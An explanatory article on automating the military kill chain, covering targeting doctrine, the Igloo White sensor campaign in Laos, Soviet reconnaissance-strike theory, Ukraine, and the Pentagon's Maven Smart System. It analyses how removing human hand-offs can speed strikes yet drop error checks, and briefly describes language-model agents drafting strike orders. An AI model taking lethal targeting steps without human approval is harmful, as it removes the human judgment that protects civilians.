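# Automating the Military Kill Chain: Linking Detection, Identification, Weapon Choice and Strike

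## The kill chain and what it means to automate it

A kill chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force finds a target, strikes it and assesses the result. American forces count six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The word "chain" conveys that a failure at any one step stops the attack. Armies have used computers for some of these steps for decades. Today software does part of the work at every step, and a single program can pass the result of one step to the next. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting and command software, which runs on a platform from Palantir. The best-known foreign examples are the Israeli army's targeting tools in Gaza.

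"Automating the kill chain" can mean that software does the work within the steps, or that people no longer intervene between them. The difference is easier to see using a single target as an example.

### One launcher, six steps

Suppose a crew has hidden a mobile missile launcher under a net in a farmyard. The steps in this example follow the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on choosing and attacking targets.

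The find step begins when a drone passes over the district and an analyst watching the video sees something long under a net in a yard that was empty last week. Her cell has to classify it. It may be a target already on the planners' list, a new target that needs quick action, or a new one that can wait. It may also not be a target, and could even belong on the no-strike list of protected places. If the cell can't tell yet, the search continues. In this case, the cell settles on "new, possibly urgent" and passes on a rough position and a provisional label.

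To fix the target, a sensor manager turns a better camera or a radar on the yard. Analysts use the new data to confirm that the object is a launcher and to work out coordinates precise enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay put, say forty minutes. Somebody then has to track it, which means keeping it in view until after the strike. If the drone runs low on fuel and the launcher drives off under cloud, the analysts must go back and fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

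Most of the deciding happens in the fourth step, called "target". Staff officers check that the attack serves the commander's priorities and that the law of war and the rules of engagement permit it. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to the farmhouse next door, make sure no friendly aircraft is in the way, and present options to whoever has the authority to approve the attack. According to the manual, this step can take a long time, and staff may start it while the earlier steps are still under way.

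In the engage step, the order goes to an aircraft crew, who must receive and understand it. Identity checks continue up to the strike in case the scene changes, for example if a school bus stops at the gate. After the strike, in the assess step, a sensor scans the yard again to help determine whether the weapon hit and whether the launcher is wrecked. This first look does not normally justify a second strike, though a confirmed miss can.

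The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out the whole kill chain, with much less coordination and a shorter approval process. So kill chains were being compressed before the current software existed.

### The planning around the chain, and its vocabulary

The six steps are part of a longer process, the joint targeting cycle, which also has six parts. The commander sets objectives and priorities; staffs study and list possible targets; they analyse which weapons or other means would work; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the missions; and everyone assesses the results. Units follow the find-fix-track-target-engage-assess steps during the fifth part. The launcher could go from video to strike in under an hour only because commanders and staffs had already settled that launchers matter, who may approve an attack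 on one, and under what restrictions. This is called dynamic targeting. A bridge that planners have studied for months goes through the same checks more slowly, which is called deliberate targeting.

Several terms from this process recur in arguments about automation, and people often blur them.

- *Detection* is noticing that an object or person of possible interest is present: something long, under a net.
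- *Identification* is deciding what or who it is, including whether it is a lawful target. It is a launcher and belongs to the enemy's army, so it is the sort of thing that forces may attack.
- *Nomination* is putting the target forward for approval and attack. American doctrine also uses the word earlier, for proposing that analysts develop a target further, so "the system nominated 200 targets" can describe quite different degrees of readiness.
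- *Vetting* is checking that the intelligence behind the target is accurate and current. Somebody asks how old the picture is, and whether the farm's owner keeps a long grain trailer.
- *Validation* is checking that attacking the target serves the commander's aims and complies with the law and the rules of engagement. A launcher can pass identification and fail here, for instance because of the family in the farmhouse.
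- *Weapon-target pairing* is choosing which available weapon or unit attacks which target. The calculation of how much of a given weapon the job needs has its own name, weaponeering.
- *Approval* is the decision, by someone with the authority, to attack.
- *Damage assessment* is the judgment afterwards of what the weapon did, to the launcher and to everything near it.

Vetting, the check most directly concerned with whether a target's file is accurate, is optional in American doctrine. The commander starts it for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may also have a civilian use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the intelligence agencies don't have enough people to handle the work. An unfavorable result does not bind the commander.

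### Three kinds of software

*Computer vision* is software that labels what is in an image. Developers train it on many thousands of pictures in which people have marked objects such as launchers and trucks, adjusting the program's internal numbers until its marks agree with the human ones. Given a new picture, the program draws a box, attaches a label and gives a score, say "launcher, 0.71". Someone has to choose the score above which a box appears on an analyst's screen. A lower threshold finds more launchers but also shows more harmless objects, such as grain trailers, wrongly labelled as launchers. A score of 0.71 means a 71 per cent chance of a launcher only if someone has checked the scores against the truth in similar conditions. In *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a walk-through of a fictional strike, the civilian-harm monitor Airwars points out that such programs have trouble with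 some settings and lighting. An enemy will try to create those conditions, for example with camouflage nets.

*Data fusion* joins reports from different sources into one record. A radar return at 14:02, an intercepted radio call at 14:05 and a drone image at 14:10 might all come from the launcher, or from three different things. The software must match reports that belong together before combining them. A wrong match could combine a tractor and an unrelated radio call into a record of a launcher that isn't there. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. According to Palantir, it can also alert a person when the data meet conditions the user has set.

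A language model produces text, and Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise such models for writing briefings and draft reports. A *language-model agent* is the same kind of model inside a program that also carries out commands. For example, the model writes "search the track database for long vehicles within two kilometres", the program runs the search and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the agent reaches its goal or stops. With the right permissions, an agent could request the second sensor, pull up the list of available aircraft and draft the strike order. Scale AI, an American AI company, has promoted this idea as "agentic warfare". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* quotes the company's description, in which AI systems would "plan, test, and execute" multi-step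 actions.

### Stages and links

Automating a *stage* means having software do the task, while automating a *link* means letting the output of one task start the next with nobody in between.

If an analyst looks at the box around the launcher and decides whether to call for a second sensor, software has automated part of a stage, but the link is still human. If the box automatically triggers the drone's redirection, a new target file and a search for available aircraft, the links are automated too, even though the detector is the same and makes the same mistakes. Airwars' fictional strike includes a small example. Software translates an intercepted text message, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency protocol. The analyst cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. Translation is a stage, but the damage comes from the link to the protocol,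 which turns a doubtful translation into a three-minute deadline.

A kill chain is automated end to end when its steps are linked without people passing results between them. A force with excellent software at all six steps would not have end-to-end automation if people still carried the results from each step to the next. Even a very crude system can be automated this way. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and flies into them. It has one narrow kind of detection, does almost no identification, and does not hand off to a person between detecting and attacking.

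There is pressure to remove links from the chain because, once the steps are fast, hand-offs between people account for nearly all the remaining delay. Suppose, with made-up figures, that each of the six steps takes five minutes and each of the five hand-offs takes ten, because a message sits in a queue or an officer is busy. The whole chain takes 80 minutes, but the launcher being targeted leaves after 40. Software that cuts every step to thirty seconds reduces the total to 53 minutes, which is still too late. Removing four of the five hand-offs as well reduces it to 13. However, the time spent on hand-offs also gives people a chance to catch mistakes, and someone might notice that the supposed launcher looks like a grain trailer.

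Here is roughly how the work divides in American practice, with the human duties as doctrine assigns them.

| Step | What software does today | Who still acts |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flags objects and changes in satellite and drone imagery | Analysts decide whether a flag deserves a closer look |
| Fix | Combines reports from several sensors into one record | Analysts confirm identity and position; sensor managers redirect sensors |
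| Track | Follows vehicles through video and sends alerts | Sensor operators keep up the watch or reassign it |
| Target | Models weapon effects and likely damage; ranks options | Staff officers validate, lawyers advise, a commander approves |
| Engage | Guides the munition to the chosen target | Staff issue the order; a crew or operator carries it out |
| Assess | Picks out changed or damaged structures in imagery | Analysts judge the result and advise on a second strike |

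It is hard to know from outside how well this describes any particular unit, but a recent survey by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, gives a partial view. It covered officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. The ten include tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in service.

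### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A *decision-support system* recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. An *autonomous weapon*, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. This second definition is close to the official American one in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive also has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular launcher in a farmyard or one formation of tanks. A munition sent to attack any launcher in the district is an autonomous weapon, because it selects the launcher itself.

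American policy does not forbid such weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials keep citing a requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for most autonomous weapons, a senior review before development and another before fielding. This text may change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

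The hard case is one where software scans 2,000 vehicles in a district and shows an officer 20 of them, each with a short file of evidence. She approves strikes on 15 and rejects the other 5. No strike happens without her approval, but she sees only the vehicles the software selected.

Under the wording of the Department of Defense directive, this software is not an autonomous weapon. The directive's glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets and cue them to operators, however few, provided that the operator makes the decision to select. Cutting 2,000 vehicles to 20 therefore counts as cueing, although one could argue that it meets the glossary's definition of target selection, which is identifying a target "for engagement". The directive may not cover the program at all, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, software that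 only produces a list needs no senior review under the directive, however the list is used afterwards.

That classification correctly reflects that the officer can stop any of these strikes, which she might not be able to do with an autonomous weapon. But it is a poor guide to how much of the choice is hers. The main effect of leaving 1,980 vehicles off the list is that the army will fail to hit some launchers. Omissions from the files are more dangerous to people on the ground. If one frame of video shows children's washing in the yard and the software did not attach that frame, the officer is checking the software's conclusion against evidence the software selected. She could be careful and still approve the strike. Her position is much better if she can open the raw video and has time to watch it, but the classification is the same in both cases.

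The label also depends on a setting that someone can change. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drone from the American firm Anduril. The company has marketed it as able to fly the whole mission with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target. The officer's software could also become part of an autonomous system. If someone added a rule that sent every file with a score above 0.95 straight to an armed drone, the software and the drone would together select and engage targets, although neither would do both. The directive's definitions treat each weapon separately, and Just Security expects this to become a problem as autonomy moves from the weapon into the network around it.

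Much therefore depends on the officer at the remaining link, and on facts about her work that no definition supplies. These include how often the files are wrong, whether a mistake made at the find step shrinks or grows before it reaches her, and how many minutes she has for each file. They also include what she would need to see, and be free to refuse, before her approval counted as her own judgment.

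## Reconnaissance-strike complexes from Igloo White to Ukraine

Soviet officers used the term *reconnaissance-strike complex* for a set of sensors, a processing centre and long-range weapons, joined so that detection leads directly to attack. The Maven Smart System is today's American version. The first large attempt, also American, began in Laos in 1967, and historians have had decades to study its results.

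Such a complex needs a sensor network to find targets as well as accurate weapons to hit them. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the US Air Force's official history of the Laos campaign, describes F-4 jets that carried laser-guided bombs there in 1971. In combat tests, a jet attacking alone scored a direct hit 61 per cent of the time. But a crew member first had to find the truck on a cockpit television screen, so the jets and their bombs weren't a complex on their own. The campaign's sensor network could send jets to a convoy that nobody had seen, but those jets then scattered unguided bomblets over the area.

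### Wiring the Ho Chi Minh Trail

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths under the jungle canopy of southern Laos. By 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had lost faith in bombing the North. He asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists, whether a barrier could stop the traffic instead. Only part of their plan survived, an electronic barrier in Laos code-named Igloo White.

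Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how aircraft dropped about 20,000 battery-powered sensors along known routes. Some were microphones that hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes. Others buried themselves like lawn darts, leaving an antenna that looked like weeds, and detected tremors in the ground. Crews dropped the sensors in strings of five or six so that at least three would survive the fall. The batteries lasted a few weeks, after which aircraft had to drop replacements.

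When a convoy passed, the sensors transmitted signals too weak to reach the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. Two IBM computers at the center held maps of the trail and the position of every sensor, and they matched each signal to a place. Analysts then worked out the convoy's speed and direction from when each string of sensors went off. If two strings 2 kilometres apart went off at 22:00 and 22:06, the trucks were travelling at 20 kilometres an hour and would reach a bend 5 kilometres past the second string at 22:21.

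By early 1969 the analysts were sending such predictions to a command aircraft. Its crew converted the predicted point into coordinates for loran, a radio navigation system, and passed them to F-4s. According to Nalty, two or more jets flew in single file to the point at the given time and saturated it with baseball-sized bomblets. In good conditions aircraft could be over a convoy within five minutes. An Air Force general told reporters in 1971 that the sensors could not locate individual trucks, so the jets covered the whole zone where the trucks were expected to be.

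Software had taken over much of the detection, but people still had to identify what the sensors picked up. Wind, thunder, rain and frogs set off the seismic sensors. Colonel Lee Burcham, who ran targeting at the centre, recalled tapes of voices that might have come from the flight line at an American base in Thailand, or from the Saigon police, through radio interference. Someone had to listen and decide whether the speakers were enemy soldiers. Later sensors made identification easier because an analyst who noticed tremors could switch on a microphone in the same device and listen for engines. The Air Force also tried a detector for the electrical noise from petrol engines' ignition. Its results matched those of the other sensors about 80 per cent of the time, but it missed diesel trucks, and lightning could trigger it.

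At first, controllers at Nakhon Phanom directed some of the strike aircraft themselves by radio. In the spring of 1969 the Seventh Air Force, which ran the bombing, put a human link back in by making the controllers pass their instructions through the command aircraft. Burcham complained that this was one of the great bottlenecks of the campaign. The change was partly practical, because radio contact faded over the southern part of the trail and pilots preferred dealing with other fliers. But General David Jones, the Seventh Air Force's vice commander, also felt that the "sensor business" was "trying to run the show". Part of the argument was about who commanded the aircraft, which faster computers would not have settled.

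In a 1969 speech excerpted in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, General William Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, predicted that data links, computer-assisted evaluation of intelligence and automated fire control would allow enemy forces to be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously". His forecast covered the steps from finding the enemy to firing at him. In Laos, the Air Force had the most trouble with the next step, establishing what it had hit.

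### Counting the trucks

The Seventh Air Force measured its success by the number of trucks destroyed or damaged, reporting 6,000 in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after that. These totals cover the whole air campaign. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the published data don't separate out the trucks that sensors had found, and the most successful truck hunters, the AC-130 gunships, mostly found their own targets. The figures therefore don't measure how well Igloo White worked by itself.

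To check claims during the 1969–70 season, reconnaissance jets flew at dawn over stretches of road where crews had reported kills the night before. In the first six weeks, their photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. Nalty gives several innocent explanations: the crews may have reported the wrong coordinates, bad weather delayed some flights by a day or more, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle. The 7 per cent is therefore a minimum. Even so, headquarters did not lower its total. Gunship crews later tried videotaping their attacks, but interpreters could verify no more than half of the reported hits, and a truck that had been hit might still be driven again.

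The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted the claims by 75 per cent, which would reduce the 20,000 trucks claimed for 1970–71 to 5,000. The percentage was arbitrary, but the agencies had reason to be suspicious. Senate staff pointed out in 1971 that the year's claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam.

The Air Force historian Eduard Mark, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, defends the claims. He found that the number of trucks North Vietnam imported roughly matched the number the Air Force said it had destroyed. This is plausible for the first season, when the Air Force claimed 4,356 trucks destroyed outright (the rest of the 6,000 were damaged). Nalty puts imports at fewer than 6,000 a year from 1968 to 1970. It seems less plausible for early 1971, when claims of destroyed trucks alone approached 10,000. North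 Vietnam did order many more trucks that year, but it was also preparing to invade the South, and most of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the invasion. Nalty thinks the orders had more to do with the coming offensive than with past losses. Because the invasion was such an obvious second reason to buy trucks, a match between imports and claims is weak evidence that the claims were accurate.

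Analysts used the count of destroyed trucks to estimate how much cargo was getting through. They subtracted the trucks reported destroyed from their estimate of the number on the trail, then multiplied the remainder by an average load. In the first season they counted each destroyed truck as 2.09 tons of lost supplies and each damaged one as 0.52. The 4,356 trucks reported destroyed and 1,653 reported damaged therefore represented about 9,960 tons. If only a quarter of those claims were true, the actual loss was about 2,490 tons, and the other 7,470 tons that the Air Force believed it had destroyed went south.

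The truck count could be inflated without anyone lying. A crew flying over dark jungle would see a flash and report a truck. Every such report raised the total, but a photograph of an empty road did not reduce it. The organisation that flew the missions also kept the count and used it to show that the missions were working. One special operations commander suspected that the airborne controllers were telling their superiors "what they want to hear". The review of the sensors after the first season was a questionnaire, and the respondents included officers from the surveillance centre itself.

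The CIA wanted to test instead whether enemy forces in South Vietnam still had the supplies to fight when they chose. Aircrews can't inflate that measure. But it is imprecise, because fighting inside South Vietnam also used up or destroyed supplies, and it can't be used to judge a particular strike. A force needs both this sort of check on the campaign and an independent assessment of individual targets.

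### Ogarkov's complexes and the American reply

Soviet theorists turned the idea into doctrine and distinguished two versions by range. In the reconnaissance-strike complex, a high-level headquarters directed missiles and aircraft against targets deep behind the front, such as airfields and reserves. In the reconnaissance-fire complex, a commander of ground troops used artillery and rocket launchers against closer targets, such as an enemy battery.

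Their best-known advocate was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984. In a May 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, he argued that these automated complexes, together with accurate long-range weapons, could make conventional arms at least ten times as destructive, bringing their effect close to that of nuclear weapons. Ogarkov lost his post a few months later. Fandom's *Nikolai Ogarkov*, a volunteer-written encyclopedia entry, attributes his removal to the interview, but Soviet military writing of the period shows no sign of a quarrel between him and the other commanders, and the armed forces' Communist Party journal was still publishing him that November. He seems more likely to have been voicing a view that many senior officers shared.

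The Soviet military worried about American hardware, above all Assault Breaker, a research programme that the Pentagon's advanced projects agency started in 1978. If war came in Europe, NATO expected Soviet tank divisions to arrive in waves. Assault Breaker was meant to destroy the later waves before they reached the front. An airborne radar would track the columns, a ground station would work out where they were heading, and a missile would fly there and release small munitions that homed in on individual tanks. This was the Igloo White sequence with radar instead of buried sensors and weapons that could find vehicles by themselves. The Pentagon never fielded it as one system. The radar work led to JSTARS, an aircraft for tracking moving vehicles, and the missile work fed into the Army's ATACMS. Soviet journals treated both Assault Breaker and JSTARS as prime examples of a reconnaissance-strike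 complex.

In Washington, Andrew Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compared American forces with those of rivals, and his staff followed the Soviet debate closely. After the Gulf War of 1991, which involved both JSTARS and guided bombs, he had the analyst Andrew Krepinevich assess whether the Soviets had been right. Krepinevich concluded in 1992 that they had broadly been right, but that armies would gain little from the new equipment until they reorganised around it. American officers came to call the change a "revolution in military affairs". According to a later study released by the Department of Defense, the Soviet military was perhaps the first to announce this revolution, and in the Russian view, superiority in it starts from superiority in sensors, communications and computing.

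### Ukraine, Russia and China

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had this doctrine and a large amount of artillery. The results depended heavily on how many people had to handle a drone's sighting before a gun fired. A Russian battery with its own reconnaissance drone could fire within minutes of spotting a target. When the sighting had to go up through one headquarters and down through another, the Ukrainians had often moved. Russian units have since paired scouting drones with the Lancet, a drone that circles and then dives onto its target, which further shortens the path from sighting to strike.

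Ukraine built its version from the bottom up, with volunteers and small firms writing much of the software. Their programs include ones that share enemy positions on a common map and send fire missions to whichever gun is suitably placed. By 2025 small attack drones had taken over much of artillery's work near the front. One team may watch a road through a scouting drone while a pilot in the same dugout flies an explosive drone at any target that appears. They hardly need a processing centre, because the observers can tell the pilot directly what they see.

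Quoted times from detection to strike are hard to compare between the two armies because the clock may start when an operator first sees a shape, or only when he recognises it as a howitzer. Either way, the hours spent searching are left out. These numbers are not enough to support the broader argument that speed wins battles.

Chinese military writers, by contrast, describe modern war as a confrontation between whole systems, each made up of sensors, networks, command posts and weapons. They look for ways to paralyse the enemy's system without destroying all its forces, which makes the links between its parts targets. Jamming a relay or blinding a satellite could disable a hundred undamaged launchers. China has built long-range missiles and many of the satellites needed to guide them, but it has not used them together in a war, so its military writing shows how its officers intend to fight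 but little about how well their approach would work.

### What better equipment has and hasn't fixed

Much of what hampered the Air Force in Laos is no longer a problem. Standard maps of the area contained errors of several thousand metres, and in 1971 technicians could need 45 minutes to work out the coordinates of a single point. A drone with satellite navigation now reports its position continuously unless it is jammed. An analyst can watch a vehicle instead of inferring its presence from ground tremors, and a cheap munition can hit it.

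Methods of deceiving these systems have developed alongside them. The North Vietnamese hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool chemical sensors and drove animals up the trail. They also learned to recognise aircraft planting sensors by their dive, which was shallower than a bomber's. Nalty cites one of their generals as saying that troops who knew roughly where a sensor lay could find and destroy it, or play it a recording of truck noises. In Ukraine, both armies put out wooden and inflatable copies of guns and air-defence launchers. A good decoy makes the enemy waste a munition, and a faster kill chain leaves less time to notice that the gun never moves or fires.

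Video has greatly improved damage assessment. Ukraine now awards its drone units points for hits, which they can spend on equipment, and requires footage, which officials outside the unit review. The Seventh Air Force had no comparable rule. But an exploding drone's camera cuts out on impact, so a second drone has to watch the target. Even then, a vehicle seen burning may already have been a wreck before the strike. The points also encourage crews to choose targets that score well.

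Commanders must also decide which targets are worth hitting. Officials who doubted the bombing in Laos estimated that enemy forces in the South needed only ten to fifteen truckloads a day from the trail. By that estimate, if aircraft stopped eighty of a hundred trucks, the remaining twenty would still be enough. Colonel William Skliar, who ran the Seventh Air Force's control centre in 1970–71, complained that the Air Force bombed the same road junctions every dry season until they looked like the moon, but the trucks kept coming.

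In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and whole divisions. When a congressman asked why the sensors had given no warning, Colonel Sheridan Moran of Air Force intelligence replied that they had detected unusual traffic. But he conceded that no one had been able to tell from the size and frequency of the convoys that the enemy was about to change tactics.

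## Maven Smart System: from detection to strike order in one program

In Laos, a detection went from a sensor to a relay aircraft, a computer centre and a command aircraft before it reached a pilot. The Maven Smart System combines most of those steps in one program. An analyst can see a vehicle in drone video, make it a target, pick an aircraft to attack it and send the order.

American officials use the name Maven for both a Pentagon programme and a software platform. The programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 and produces computer-vision models, among much else. The platform, the Maven Smart System, shows those models' output on a map alongside the military's other information about the area. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the vision models as one of many feeds into the platform.

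The other feeds include satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, troop positions and documents. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the programme, reported that in 2024 Maven drew on 179 sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal.

Palantir supplies the software that combines all this and displays it, but much of the rest of the system comes from other organisations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the Pentagon, has been responsible for producing vision models. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, counted at least 21 companies that had worked on Maven. So if the system labels a grain trailer as a launcher, the error may come from a model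 that Palantir didn't build.

Probasco calls Maven a decision-support system. It is not a weapon, and Palantir says that people select and approve the targets. Its ownership is less clear. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that calls Maven a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform, yet the Pentagon pays for licences to use it. "Owned" may refer only to the data and interfaces in Maven, which belong to the Defense Department according to the same message.

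### From drone video to a permanent programme

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven in 2017 to label drone video that nobody had time to watch, and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Google supplied some of the early technology but withdrew in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. Palantir joined the project soon afterwards. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then shaped the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, with developers delivering changes in 90-day cycles. In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", an approved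 program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. His memo also put the Pentagon's AI office in charge of Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.

Most of those people probably never choose a target. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marines now file routine situation reports through a Maven application, and that some 5,500 Marines used the system in a single month. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes its spread into supply, readiness and budgeting. The user count therefore reflects how widely the Pentagon has adopted the platform and is a poor measure of how many people work on strikes.

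The Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion in fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a request of more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, which may be part of that $2.3 billion. NATO acquired a version in 2025, and Poland signed its own contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

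### One target on the screen

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the process at a Palantir event in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* is a third-party transcript with notes on what was on the screen. Together with CSIS's account of other demonstrations, it lets readers follow one vehicle through the program.

As a drone films a road, a vision model puts a labelled yellow box around a vehicle, and the program places that vehicle on the map. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The computer has done all of this, and so far the analyst has only chosen which kinds of data to see.

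She can then open other sensors' views of the same spot before deciding whether to confirm the label or correct it. CSIS calls this check quick and straightforward, which is good for her workload but doesn't tell us how many wrong labels she would catch. People do notice some problems at this point. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm perform worse as the weather changed, and developers then improved it.

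Stanley's talk, though, includes no separate step for confirming the label. He turns a detection into a target with "left click, right click, left click", which puts the vehicle on a target board. The software creates the target's record and adds the detection to it. People then move the target through the board's columns, and Stanley said that each column stands for a different kind of decision.

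American doctrine requires checks, such as validation and the commander's approval, that belong somewhere on this board. Probasco reports that Maven can pass a request up the chain of command for approval. But Stanley didn't show who approves the strike or what that person reads first, so viewers of his demonstration learn little about the step where most of the deciding is supposed to happen.

Next the program finds aircraft and other units that could make the attack and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The analyst clicks on one. In Flecto's notes, whose details may not be accurate, a unit called STRYKER1 is at the top of the list, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target. Users can also change the ranking criteria, according to the notes.

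Another click sends the order. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, an article on a military enthusiasts' site, says that Maven can connect directly to the Army's artillery fire-control software. With that connection, nobody has to retype the coordinates. After the strike, the analyst watches the target through whatever sensors cover it, and Maven stores the damage assessment. Real assessments are seldom as clear-cut as the one in the demonstration, which, according to Flecto's notes, ended with the target more than 95 per cent destroyed and no collateral damage.

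A person is still involved at every step in this sequence, but Maven has automated the transfer of information between steps. An analyst who decided that a detection should go forward used to have to type it into another system or make a slide. Now she only has to decide, and if she is in a hurry, she may spend only as long deciding as it takes to click three times. A software rule could just as easily send the detection forward without her.

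### Demonstrations, exercises and operations

Nearly everything the public knows about Maven's screen comes from demonstrations by people who want the program to succeed. A 2023 Palantir video, for example, illustrated features that the company was still planning. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the 18th Airborne Corps had demonstrated an unclassified version for her.

The exercises are better evidence. Probasco's team attended one in June 2023 and interviewed soldiers and developers over several months. Scarlet Dragon exercises begin with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds, so soldiers have taken targets from detection to impact with real weapons. According to Sandboxx, Maven first sent a fire order to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test. But these were practice targets, with no crews trying to hide them and no civilians living nearby.

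Accounts of real operations describe a wider range of uses but give less detail. Tom's Hardware says American forces used Maven during the 2021 Kabul airlift and to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022. By 2023, according to Sandboxx, Maven was generating artillery fire missions from Qatar. Defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first four days of the 2026 war with Iran.

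That last claim establishes that the military used Maven in a large war, but not what Maven did for any particular strike. A vision model might have found the target in that morning's imagery, or planners might have listed the building years earlier and used Maven only to choose an aircraft. Officials could say Maven helped with either strike, though the first would depend far more on the software. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that people always make the final decision, but he didn't name the AI tools they were using. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, according to Newsmax.

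### Eight or nine systems become one

Stanley said in March 2026 that the targeting work he had just shown used to require eight or nine systems. By September he was saying "six, eight, ten", so the exact number is uncertain. How analysts worked is better documented. *Defense Command and Control*, a 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a "swivel chair" approach, in which an analyst reads data from several displays and then enters it by hand into another system. This is partly because the systems store data in different formats or at different levels of secrecy. CSIS adds that analysts sometimes worked from printouts collected at terminals in different places. Cukor recalled that people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

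Project Maven's staff at first expected better detection to solve the problem, so they installed vision models wherever they could. Then, at a Scarlet Dragon exercise, they found an operations centre that ran on whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. In Stanley's words, the models had solved the problem of "one individual in the entire chain". The new detections went into the same slow process as the old ones.

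The Pentagon sees merging the systems as a way to remove unnecessary work. Each manual transfer takes time and gives someone a chance to mistype a coordinate or use an old copy. Probasco likewise describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and openings for error. CSIS goes further and says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives figures only for speed, not for the quality of judgment.

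One objection to removing these transfers is that anyone who retypes a record may notice a mistake in it, and this check disappears along with the retyping. Fewer people also read the records. With Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Agreement between two officers also becomes less reassuring, because both may be looking at the same mistaken record. This objection applies even when a person clicks at every step, so it differs from the warning by United Nations experts about AI targeting without human intervention.

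Which effect is larger depends on how often people introduced errors while copying and how often they caught errors that were already there. In a made-up example, a target passes through eight systems, so people copy its record seven times. Each time, the person copying has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake and a 10 per cent chance of noticing if the target itself is wrong. Over the seven copies, people would add a mistake to about 7 per cent of sound records and catch about 52 per cent of wrong targets.

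Now send 1,000 targets through, 50 of them wrong from the start. The old process lets about 24 of the 50 through and damages about 65 of the good records, so nearly 90 come out faulty. A merged system with no copying and no proofreading lets through all 50, which is clearly better. But suppose that 200 of the 1,000 were wrong at the start. The old process then produces about 150 faulty records and the merged one 200. With these rates, merging does more harm than good once more than about 12 per cent of the incoming targets are wrong. (The sum leaves out copying mistakes that somebody later corrects, so it is a little unfair to the old process.)

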